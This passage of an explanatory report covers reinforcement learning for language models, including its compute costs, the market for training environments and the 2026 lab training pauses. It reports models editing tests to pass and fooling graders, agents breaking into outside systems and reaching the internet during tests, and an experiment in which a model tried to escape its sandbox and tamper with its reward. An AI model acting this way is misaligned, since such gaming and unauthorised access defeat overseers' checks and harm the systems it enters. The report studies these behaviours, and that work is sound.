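These shares would not carry over directly to a general language model. The chess models' pretraining was all about chess, whereas most of a general model's pretraining does little for any single test. Pretraining also gives a general model more than reasoning, including the knowledge to answer questions about law or cooking. The researchers measured compute in arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take different amounts of time in the two stages. The direction of the result is more useful than the numbers, and it matches the rise from R1-Zero's 3.75% to the near-equal split that Ord inferred for Grok 4.

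As a check outside chess, the team pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. It saved 14 versions during the run, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning on about 25,000 maths problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again ended up better, and those pretrained on more text improved faster. However, all 14 came from one run at one model size, so the test supports the link between pretraining loss and the final result but not the findings about model size or the best split.

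### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only helps a model use abilities it already has, a lab has to improve pretraining to give the model new ones. Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2025. Shen and colleagues describe Yue's results as showing that base models matched or beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts at a problem.

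The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model much better at problem X but almost stops it from solving problem Y. These numbers are invented:

| | Problem X | Problem Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
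| After reinforcement learning, 1 attempt | 60% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | Nearly 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning, 256 attempts | Nearly 100% | 23% | 61% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems if someone can check 256 answers. The chess models showed a milder form of this pattern. Reinforcement learning steadily improved their first attempts, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for all except the smallest model.

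Shen and colleagues also used chess to compare the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, which they estimated from 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the earlier policy, it would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This would make the most likely move more likely without changing the order of the moves. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

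The observed changes fitted that pattern only moderately and varied with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It was also more likely to strengthen a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why the models' scores over 16 attempts hardly improved.

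These findings conflict less than the two sides' summaries suggest. A base model that gives a move a 4% probability would find it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of getting all three right in one attempt is about 1 in 16,000. Whether a model that succeeds so rarely already has the ability is mostly a matter of definition. For a user with one question and no way to check the answer, the model doesn't have it, and reinforcement learning makes a real difference.

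Other studies give mixed evidence on how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining. Shen and colleagues cite two of them. Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning combined pretrained skills into new ones, while Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities after 16,000 GPU-hours of training. The chess models learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and more training did not remove their difficulty with solutions longer than five moves.

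### Transfer from maths to other subjects

Tan and colleagues tested whether training on maths helped their models in other subjects. The training improved results on four other maths tests, from school problems to the AIME, but gains on programming problems and graduate-level science questions were marginal. Larger models became worse at logic puzzles. The researchers described the transfer to other subjects as "negligible".

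Some tests were small, with 200 logic puzzles and 164 programming problems, so a change of a few points could be due to chance. The training used only maths, whereas commercial labs mix many kinds of task. R1-Zero, trained on a mix of subjects, had also improved on factual questions. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on both maths and code, and it improved steadily at both.

Pretraining appealed to labs partly because a single run improved a model on many tasks. Reinforcement learning lacks this advantage if it improves mainly what the model practises. A lab then needs tasks and graders for every skill it wants to sell, and a shortage of tasks can limit progress before compute does. One study of training on one subject can't settle how general this weak transfer is, but it suggests that a single huge maths run is a poor way to train a general assistant.

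### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord argued that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. He started from the two AIME charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, whose compute axes had no numbers:

1. Each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.
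2. The second improvement is about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take twice as many tenfold increases. That makes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100.
3. OpenAI's launch chart for o3 roughly agreed. Accuracy on another version of the AIME went from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute rose 10,000-fold.
4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates held that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more compute per answer. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again gives 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

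Ord estimated that labs had already increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute, because reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of the total. Another million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would multiply total training compute by about a million. Grok 4 had used 200,000 chips, so a lab would need five data centres of that size for each of those chips. Ord concluded that labs might get one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and that later gains would have to come from letting models write longer answers, which costs money with every use.

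Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed reply. Epoch AI accepts that longer answers are often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost almost nothing compared with pretraining. Epoch AI adds that results from the best recipe in the Meta study rose more than twice as steeply as those from GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3.

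The formula from Khatri and colleagues shows how uncertain Ord's exchange rate is. On their curve, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times more compute, or about 5 times with their B of 1.7. Ord's estimate of 10,000 times corresponds to a B of about 0.3, if the possible gain runs from 0% to 100% accuracy. The comparison is rough because their curve describes a small model's progress on problems like those it trained on, while Ord's describes a leading lab's progress on an exam. A steep curve that stops at 65% may also be worth less than a slow one that continues to 90%. Still, the two estimates are too far apart to support a precise forecast of when reinforcement learning becomes too expensive.

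Epoch AI also expects the extra cost of long answers to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach a similar score. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. It warned that small models trained to imitate large ones can look better on benchmarks than they are in practice.

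Falling prices weaken Ord's argument about running costs more than his argument about training. Once a lab spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending multiplies its training bill by 5.5, even if better algorithms make the increase more productive. The chess study suggests that the lab could spend some of that money on improving the base model, so that each later increase in reinforcement learning brings a larger gain. Labs returned to larger pretraining runs from late 2025, although Ord had thought pretraining had stalled.

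### Karpathy's complaint about the thin signal

Andrej Karpathy objected to how little a model learns from each attempt. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he described a model that makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and gets three right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including any wrong turns along the way. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review their solution and decide which parts had been useful.

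*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), an earlier essay by Ord, makes a similar criticism. It estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

Averaging over many attempts answers part of Karpathy's objection. In the earlier GRPO example, 4 of 16 attempts were right, and each right attempt had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones contain the same useless detour. The two right attempts add 3.46 to the detour's total advantage and the six wrong ones subtract 3.46, so on average training does not reinforce it. If a useful check appears in three right attempts and three wrong ones, its total is +3.46, and training makes it more common. The algorithm can therefore separate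 useful steps from useless ones, but only by comparing many attempts, which is why it needs so much compute.

Counting bits of feedback also understates how much a model can learn from them. R1-Zero received at most one bit for each of its 5.3 million attempts, indicating whether the answer was right, which adds up to about 660 kilobytes. That is too little to have taught it mathematics from nothing, which fits the evidence that pretraining supplied most of its ability. But AlphaGo Zero mastered Go from a similar number of win-or-loss results, because its search turned them into a correction at every move. Nobody has an equally reliable way to turn final results into corrections at each step of reasoning in language.

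Labs have tried to get more feedback from each attempt by having another language model grade each step. Karpathy called this tricky because the model in training finds nonsense that the grader scores highly. In one of his examples, a model began its solutions sensibly and then wrote "dhdhdhdh", and the grader gave them full marks. Adding that example to the grader's training data fixes one weakness but leaves others. He expected several more major changes to the training methods, but he rated reinforcement learning well above the imitation that came before it. With reinforcement learning, a model can improve without an expert's solution to copy, and it may find answers that no person would.

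Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared rewards for steps with rewards for final answers under the same compute budget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, and the 7-billion-parameter step grader used part of the budget. The best run with step grading solved 71.4% of the test problems and the best run with final-answer rewards solved 70.8%, a difference of three problems in 500. They used one family of models and few repeated runs, so the result is weak evidence either way. Step rewards may not be worth the extra compute, since running the grader leaves less for the model's own attempts.

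## The market for reinforcement-learning environments, 2025–2026

Labs could pretrain models on text from the web, but no comparable stock of reinforcement-learning tasks with graders existed, so they had to make most of their tasks or pay others to make them. Jack Clark had called environments a strategic battleground in 2016. By 2025, startups were selling environments to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

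A useful task is one that a program or another model can grade. Some attempts at it must fail and some succeed, or GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Labs also need varied tasks, since Tan and colleagues found that practice on maths hardly helped with other subjects. DeepSeek could take maths problems from exams and contests, but no public archive holds thousands of expense reports with a program to grade each one.

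Labs outsourced much of this work because copying a website is slow, routine programming, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Large data suppliers can also staff a project faster than a lab can hire. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that the suppliers' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning workers who are ready to start.

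### A code repository and a copied spreadsheet

A repository is a folder holding a program's source code and the history of its changes. Public repositories on the website GitHub contain many bugs that developers have already fixed, and a seller or lab can turn these into tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, did this with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories:

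1. **Select.** The pipeline keeps changes that developers accepted, that fix a clearly described problem, and that add or alter tests.
2. **Install.** A language model reads the project's files and writes the commands needed to set the program up.
3. **Check.** The pipeline runs the tests before and after the developer's fix. At least one test must fail before it, every failing test must pass after it, and no test that already worked may break.

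Only 21,336 of the changes, fewer than 5%, became tasks. In training, the model receives the code as it stood before the fix, and the grader runs the tests on the model's edited version. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each repository by adding bugs to working code, for example by swapping the two branches of an if/else statement. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

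Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their private code. The fix for a bug in that code can't have been in a model's pretraining data unless the code leaked.

The second product is a working copy of an office application, such as Excel. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent receives raw sales data and has to create a pivot table that summarizes revenue by region. Depending on the design, the agent clicks on a picture of the screen or sends commands through a software interface. The grader then compares its table with a reference solution. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

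OpenAI's Universe had tried to use existing programs unchanged, which left most of its Flash games without a reward. Someone who builds a copy of a program controls the copy's data, so a grader can check whether the agent made the right change. Sellers also combine copies. For example, an agent might be writing code when a message asking for a different feature arrives in a copy of Slack, the workplace chat program.

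### Prices, and the cost of a $1,000 task

The best public price information comes from Barber and Denain, who held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more. Many of them had founded companies that sell environments. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, and the price for a complex product comes from a single interviewee.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering |
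| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Contract with a lab | Often six to seven figures a quarter |

A $20,000 website copy that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task. A $300,000 copy with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each, so a copy can cost as much as the tasks written for it. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would have cost about $6 million.

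Mechanize, a startup that sells software-engineering tasks, argued in August 2025 that labs would soon pay far more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, first estimated the compute that a lab would spend on one task:

- An attempt would use 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $7.50.
- A training run would make 64 attempts at the task, for $480.
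- The lab would use the task in five runs, for $2,400.

A $1,000 task would therefore cost $3,400 in total, 29% of it for the task itself. For a $200 task, that share is 8%, so saving on it hardly reduces the total. If the cheap task is broken, the lab also wastes the compute. Suppose, using invented rates, that 60% of $200 tasks and 95% of $1,000 tasks are usable. The table gives the total cost per usable task.

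| Compute spent on each task | $200 tasks, 60% usable | $1,000 tasks, 95% usable |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $4,333 | $3,579 |
| $480 | $1,133 | $1,558 |

Expensive tasks are the better buy if a lab spends $2,400 of compute on each task, but cheap ones are better if it spends $480. The conclusion depends heavily on the $2,400, which was a forecast for 2026. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in 2025, and Erdil and colleagues assumed that they would become five times longer within a year. At the 2025 length, the compute would cost about $480. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. Mechanize treated it as the income a lab gives up by training, but the chips probably cost less to run. Mechanize also took its figure of 64 attempts per task from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek reported 16 per problem, which would reduce the $2,400 to $600. A lab could also spot many broken tasks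 after a few attempts, before it had spent the full amount.

Mechanize, which sells the labour-intensive kind of task and so had an interest in the forecast, predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. The usual range Barber and Denain heard goes up to $2,000.

### Sellers and their revenue

Surge, Mercor and Turing already supplied labs with data made or labelled by people, and they added environments as demand grew. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and had set up a new unit to build environments. Mechanize specialises in coding environments, and Fleet in environments that copy applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Prime Intellect runs an open hub where developers share environments, and sells the computing power to run them.

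In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling reinforcement-learning environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The Information reported that investors were hearing pitches from dozens of reinforcement learning startups a week.

Revenue grew quickly in 2026. Fleet went from $1 million in annualized revenue to more than $60 million in well under a year, according to one person who spoke to The Information about the company's funding talks. Fleet calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had sold about $15 million in three months, an amount that a handful of seven-figure contracts could account for. Snorkel AI, which switched from selling software to datasets and environments, reached $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to its chief executive in Reuters'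 *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion*.

| Seller | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over $2 billion (June 2026) | $20 billion | About 10 | The company |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million (September 2026) | $3.5 billion | About 10 | The company |
| Fleet | Over $60 million (2026) | About $750 million, in talks | About 12 | One unnamed person |

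Mercor's figures come from *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). They overstate spending on environments, because Mercor mostly sells the work of human experts. It also pays those experts 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which leaves it $600 million to $800 million of a $2 billion total. None of these companies reports its environment sales separately. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) cites a February statement by the data company Scale AI that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve reinforcement learning environments, but this doesn't measure their share of revenue.

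Some valuations depend on much further growth. A Chinese data seller was valued at $1 billion with $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. The valuation is 33 times its orders, more than three times the ratio for Mercor or Snorkel.

### Buyers and the $1 billion report

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain also describe this as a discussion, but some other outlets reported it as a plan. No public source shows how much Anthropic then spent. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, about 40 times the number of GitHub tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. Using them all would take another $2.4 billion of compute under Mechanize's assumptions. An environment budget of $1 billion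 is large but possible for a company of Anthropic's size, especially if it included expensive application copies and exclusive deals.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was buying heavily. Kourabi and Patel believe it worked with more than a dozen environment companies and was often a new seller's first customer. They think it wanted many suppliers so that competition would lower prices. They believe OpenAI bought from fewer companies but spent more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams bought their own environments. Google also owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it has less need to pay for imitations of office software. These are one firm's beliefs about private contracts, and it does not say how it reached most of them.

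Sellers depend on very few customers. Mercor got about 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 from makers of foundation models such as GPT and Claude, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, told Shao that four of the top five US closed-model labs were paying customers. With nine employees and annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, it can do well for now, but losing one lab would remove a large part of its business.

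The two clearest setbacks for suppliers came from losing customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and several labs then mostly stopped using Scale so that a rival would not see what data they wanted. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a security breach, and Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely. Mercor said the effect on customer and contractor data was "very limited", and its revenue continued to grow.

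Labs are also building more environments themselves. This avoids paying the seller's margin and keeps a lab's training priorities private, and some tasks, such as AI research, need expertise that labs already have. OpenAI is building an in-house team for human data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Riley reports that Mercor is now seeking customers in other industries, offering each company a private benchmark and further training for its models. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications and had raised $43 million four months earlier. Mercor's chief executive had already invested in Deeptune, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, so the sale is weak evidence of what an unconnected buyer would have paid.

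Labs can also avoid buying environments by using synthetic tasks. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company started from an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points across six tests of office work. It chose and ran the comparison itself, so this is weak evidence that labs can do without outside sellers. Snorkel's chief executive expects useful data to need both human experts and automated methods for the foreseeable future, but his company sells that combination.

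### Difficulty, cheating and wrong marks

A task that no attempt solves may be very hard, or it may be impossible because, for example, a file is missing. Failed attempts alone aren't enough to tell which. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row 27% of the time and 128 times in a row 8% of the time. This is one reason labs want a pass rate of at least 2–3%. A founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable if a second person has completed it without seeing the solution.

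Labs also want tasks of varying difficulty. One interviewee suggested combining tasks the model never solves with others it solves 5% and 30% of the time. As training improves the model on the easier tasks, it starts to solve some of the ones it always failed. The lab can drop a task once the model's pass rate reaches about 70%.

Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for the best models. One task in an 88-task Halluminate test gave an agent 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and asked it to revise a contract document as the terms of the deal changed. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the test. A copied application lasts longer because a lab can write harder tasks for it and reuse it with later models.

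Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. A coding agent might search the web for the published fix, or find it in a later version of the repository that the builder forgot to remove. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that an outside evaluator found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard task fail without cheating and one passes by rewriting the tests, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size, and each of the others −0.26. A loophole is therefore most harmful on the hard tasks that labs pay most for.

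Builders can delete the later versions and run a fresh copy of the tests after each attempt, but they have to think of each loophole first. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". According to Patel and Kourabi, Anthropic considerably reduced cheating in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring. Interviewees still considered preventing it a top priority, even though newer models cheated less.

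A grader can also reject correct work. If the grader for the pivot-table task requires regions in rows, it might fail an agent that put them in columns. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are right but the grader accepts only the 4 that match the reference layout. The other 4 get the same −0.58 as the wrong attempts, so training discourages correct solutions. Checking the task against the reference solution won't reveal this, because the reference always passes, so a builder has to try several different correct solutions. Unit tests also measure code narrowly, since two programs can pass the same tests while only one is easy to maintain.

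Labs often have another language model grade work such as a legal memo against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Grading with rubrics extends reinforcement learning to work that ordinary programs can't check, but it brings back the danger Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured, because the model being trained can learn to write answers that the grader overrates.

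### Doubts about the market and about the method

Many of the environments on sale are low quality. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders have an AI write a copy of a real website and don't check it properly. An agent trained on such a copy can learn to work around bugs that the real product doesn't have. Builders find it hard to grow without lowering quality, because each new group of contractors needs managers and its work needs checking. One founder said this difficulty was the main limit on the company's revenue.

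In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg advised founders to hesitate and mocked the products as "unusually lucrative Next.js apps", referring to a common toolkit for building websites. Startups face financial risk when a few labs buy most of their output, encourage new competitors and build their own environments. But the environments could still be useful to labs for training even if the startups' investors lose money.

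Even a full $1 billion would have been only about 5% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, although the two figures are for different companies. Environments may still be important, because a lab may need only a modest number of good tasks to use a great deal of compute. Mechanize estimates that a lab would spend $2,400 of compute on a single task. The real limit may also be the supply of good tasks, because a lab can order more chips more easily than it can find people to write and check thousands of problems.

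Labs spent their own money on these environments, which is strong evidence that they expected more reinforcement learning to be worthwhile, but much weaker evidence of how much the method can improve models. In the Meta experiments, results levelled off with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. New tasks might raise that limit, but the team did not test this. Wu expects training data to become more specialised by industry. If training on software made a model good at banking, a lab would have little reason to buy banking environments. Demand for banking environments is consistent with the weak transfer that Tan and colleagues measured, though labs might also buy a wide range of environments because they hope that variety itself produces general skill.

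A lab can also use environments without reinforcement learning, by collecting successful attempts and using them for supervised fine-tuning. One founder said this appealed to labs that were behind and found large reinforcement learning runs difficult. Reinforcement learning remained the main use, and one seller's employee put demand for it at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, who has invested in Prime Intellect, wrote in 2025 that he was "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", as Çelebi reports. If he is right, labs could keep buying environments even after they find a better way than reinforcement learning to learn from them.

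## Where labs and new companies placed their bets in 2026

The large labs committed themselves to more reinforcement learning by buying environments, but none gave up pretraining. Google DeepMind credited pretraining with much of Gemini 3's improvement. In late 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had been about to start pretraining a new model but had postponed it until January. Several well-known researchers pursued other approaches at new companies with far less money. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, while Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun expect progress to require methods that the large labs are not relying on.

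### Gemini 3 and the case for more pretraining

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a year after the reports of disappointing results from larger models. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the team had improved both pretraining and post-training. He said the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight", and that post-training still had a lot of room for better algorithms.

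Google's launch figures are consistent with this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answering these factual questions depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. But Google published neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a larger training run and how much from better data or network design. Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead on Gemini 3 and one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, said a month later that the field was moving from effectively unlimited data to limited data, which makes design and data quality more important. Vinyals's claim therefore counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving models, but it doesn't show how much each extra unit of compute improved them.

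### What the other labs disclosed about their training mix

In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said it had used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, a figure labs rarely disclose. For R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the figure had been 3.75%. DeepSeek had done more than any other company to publicise reinforcement learning on a base model, but it also wanted a better base model. In the same report, it admitted that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and said it planned to fix this with more pretraining compute.

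For xAI, the clearest evidence is still the Grok 4 launch chart from July 2025, which Ord had read as showing an equal split.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that they work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but not how they divide their effort between the two. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, that it improved the model's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Anthropic described moving researchers from both pretraining and reinforcement learning to security. Neither statement gives the compute used for either stage.

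Smaller companies can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from an open model. In *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026) estimates that 1,000 reinforcement learning steps on the open model GLM-5 cost about $50,000, for a three-day run on long coding tasks. That is about $50 a step, compared with $19 for R1-Zero, whose maths and coding-contest problems needed much shorter attempts. Brown works for Prime Intellect, which sells such training. To teach a model several skills, he prefers to train a separate specialist in each from the same base model, then have one model learn from all of them. He finds this more reliable than teaching all the skills together.

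### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test the agents were taking. OpenAI was also finding early signs that Astra might be unusually capable at hacking. In response, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

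Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments were still waiting for human review.

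OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to September 2, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start around September 20.

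| Lab | What it stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month, from April | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
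| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, in August | Unauthorised access during tests |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 | A model reached the internet |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment |

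These events are some evidence of how large reinforcement learning had become. OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026), experts said the compute for investigating the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is roughly 20 to 75 times the estimated rental cost of R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning run.

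OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (text generation) it monitors. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generation. In the Meta experiments, 64 of every 80 chips generated attempts, so monitoring at that rate would need about 13 more chips, or 16% more for the whole run. OpenAI's proportions may differ, but it was willing to use a large amount of extra compute to keep training this way.

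By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than its automated review and human checkers could handle, though it did not say how many it had. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In February it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

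To study the effects of faulty training environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did these things less before the training. Because the experiment deliberately used only faulty environments, it doesn't show how often such behavior emerges in an ordinary training run.

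The pauses are weaker evidence of the balance between the two methods. During pretraining a model only predicts text, while in reinforcement learning it runs code and uses tools, sometimes with internet access. A lab worried about agents escaping would pause reinforcement learning first, even if pretraining used ten times as much compute.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

The last row of the table concerns pretraining. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main reason was to allow time to improve the security around the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment, and no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown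 in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

Outsiders can't check either the original date or the new one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the IPO prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the commentary accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic's plan to pretrain a new frontier model, two years after the debate about whether pretraining had hit a wall, is better evidence of its bets than the delay is. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice in the race with other labs.

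### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton published a paper called "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits in fields such as maths, coding and science, and that agents would soon improve mainly by acting and observing the results. They wanted four changes:

- An agent should live through one long stream of experience, over months or years, instead of separate conversations.
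- It should act on the world directly, through computers or machines.
- Its rewards should come from what happens. A person who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than a person who has only read it.
- It should plan with a world model, its own prediction of what its actions will cause, and so find ways of reasoning that people don't use.

Their main argument, on the third point, is that raters in RLHF judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't learn an idea that is better than the rater realises. Training on a measured result, such as a lower resting heart rate, doesn't have this limit.

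Their best example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It also used a pretrained language model, and a program can check every formal proof. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can greatly extend what a system learns from human data in mathematics, but it is not evidence that an agent can do without that data.

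Real outcomes also arrive slowly. If an agent learned only once a month whether its health advice worked, collecting the 5.3 million graded attempts that R1-Zero needed would take about 440,000 agents working at once for a year. Lambert made a related objection in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, arguing that successful reinforcement learning relies on many repeated or parallel attempts, which are less often possible on harder real tasks. He thought existing agents were probably trained on the shorter tasks that make up a long job instead of on its final result.

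### Sutton's objection to language models

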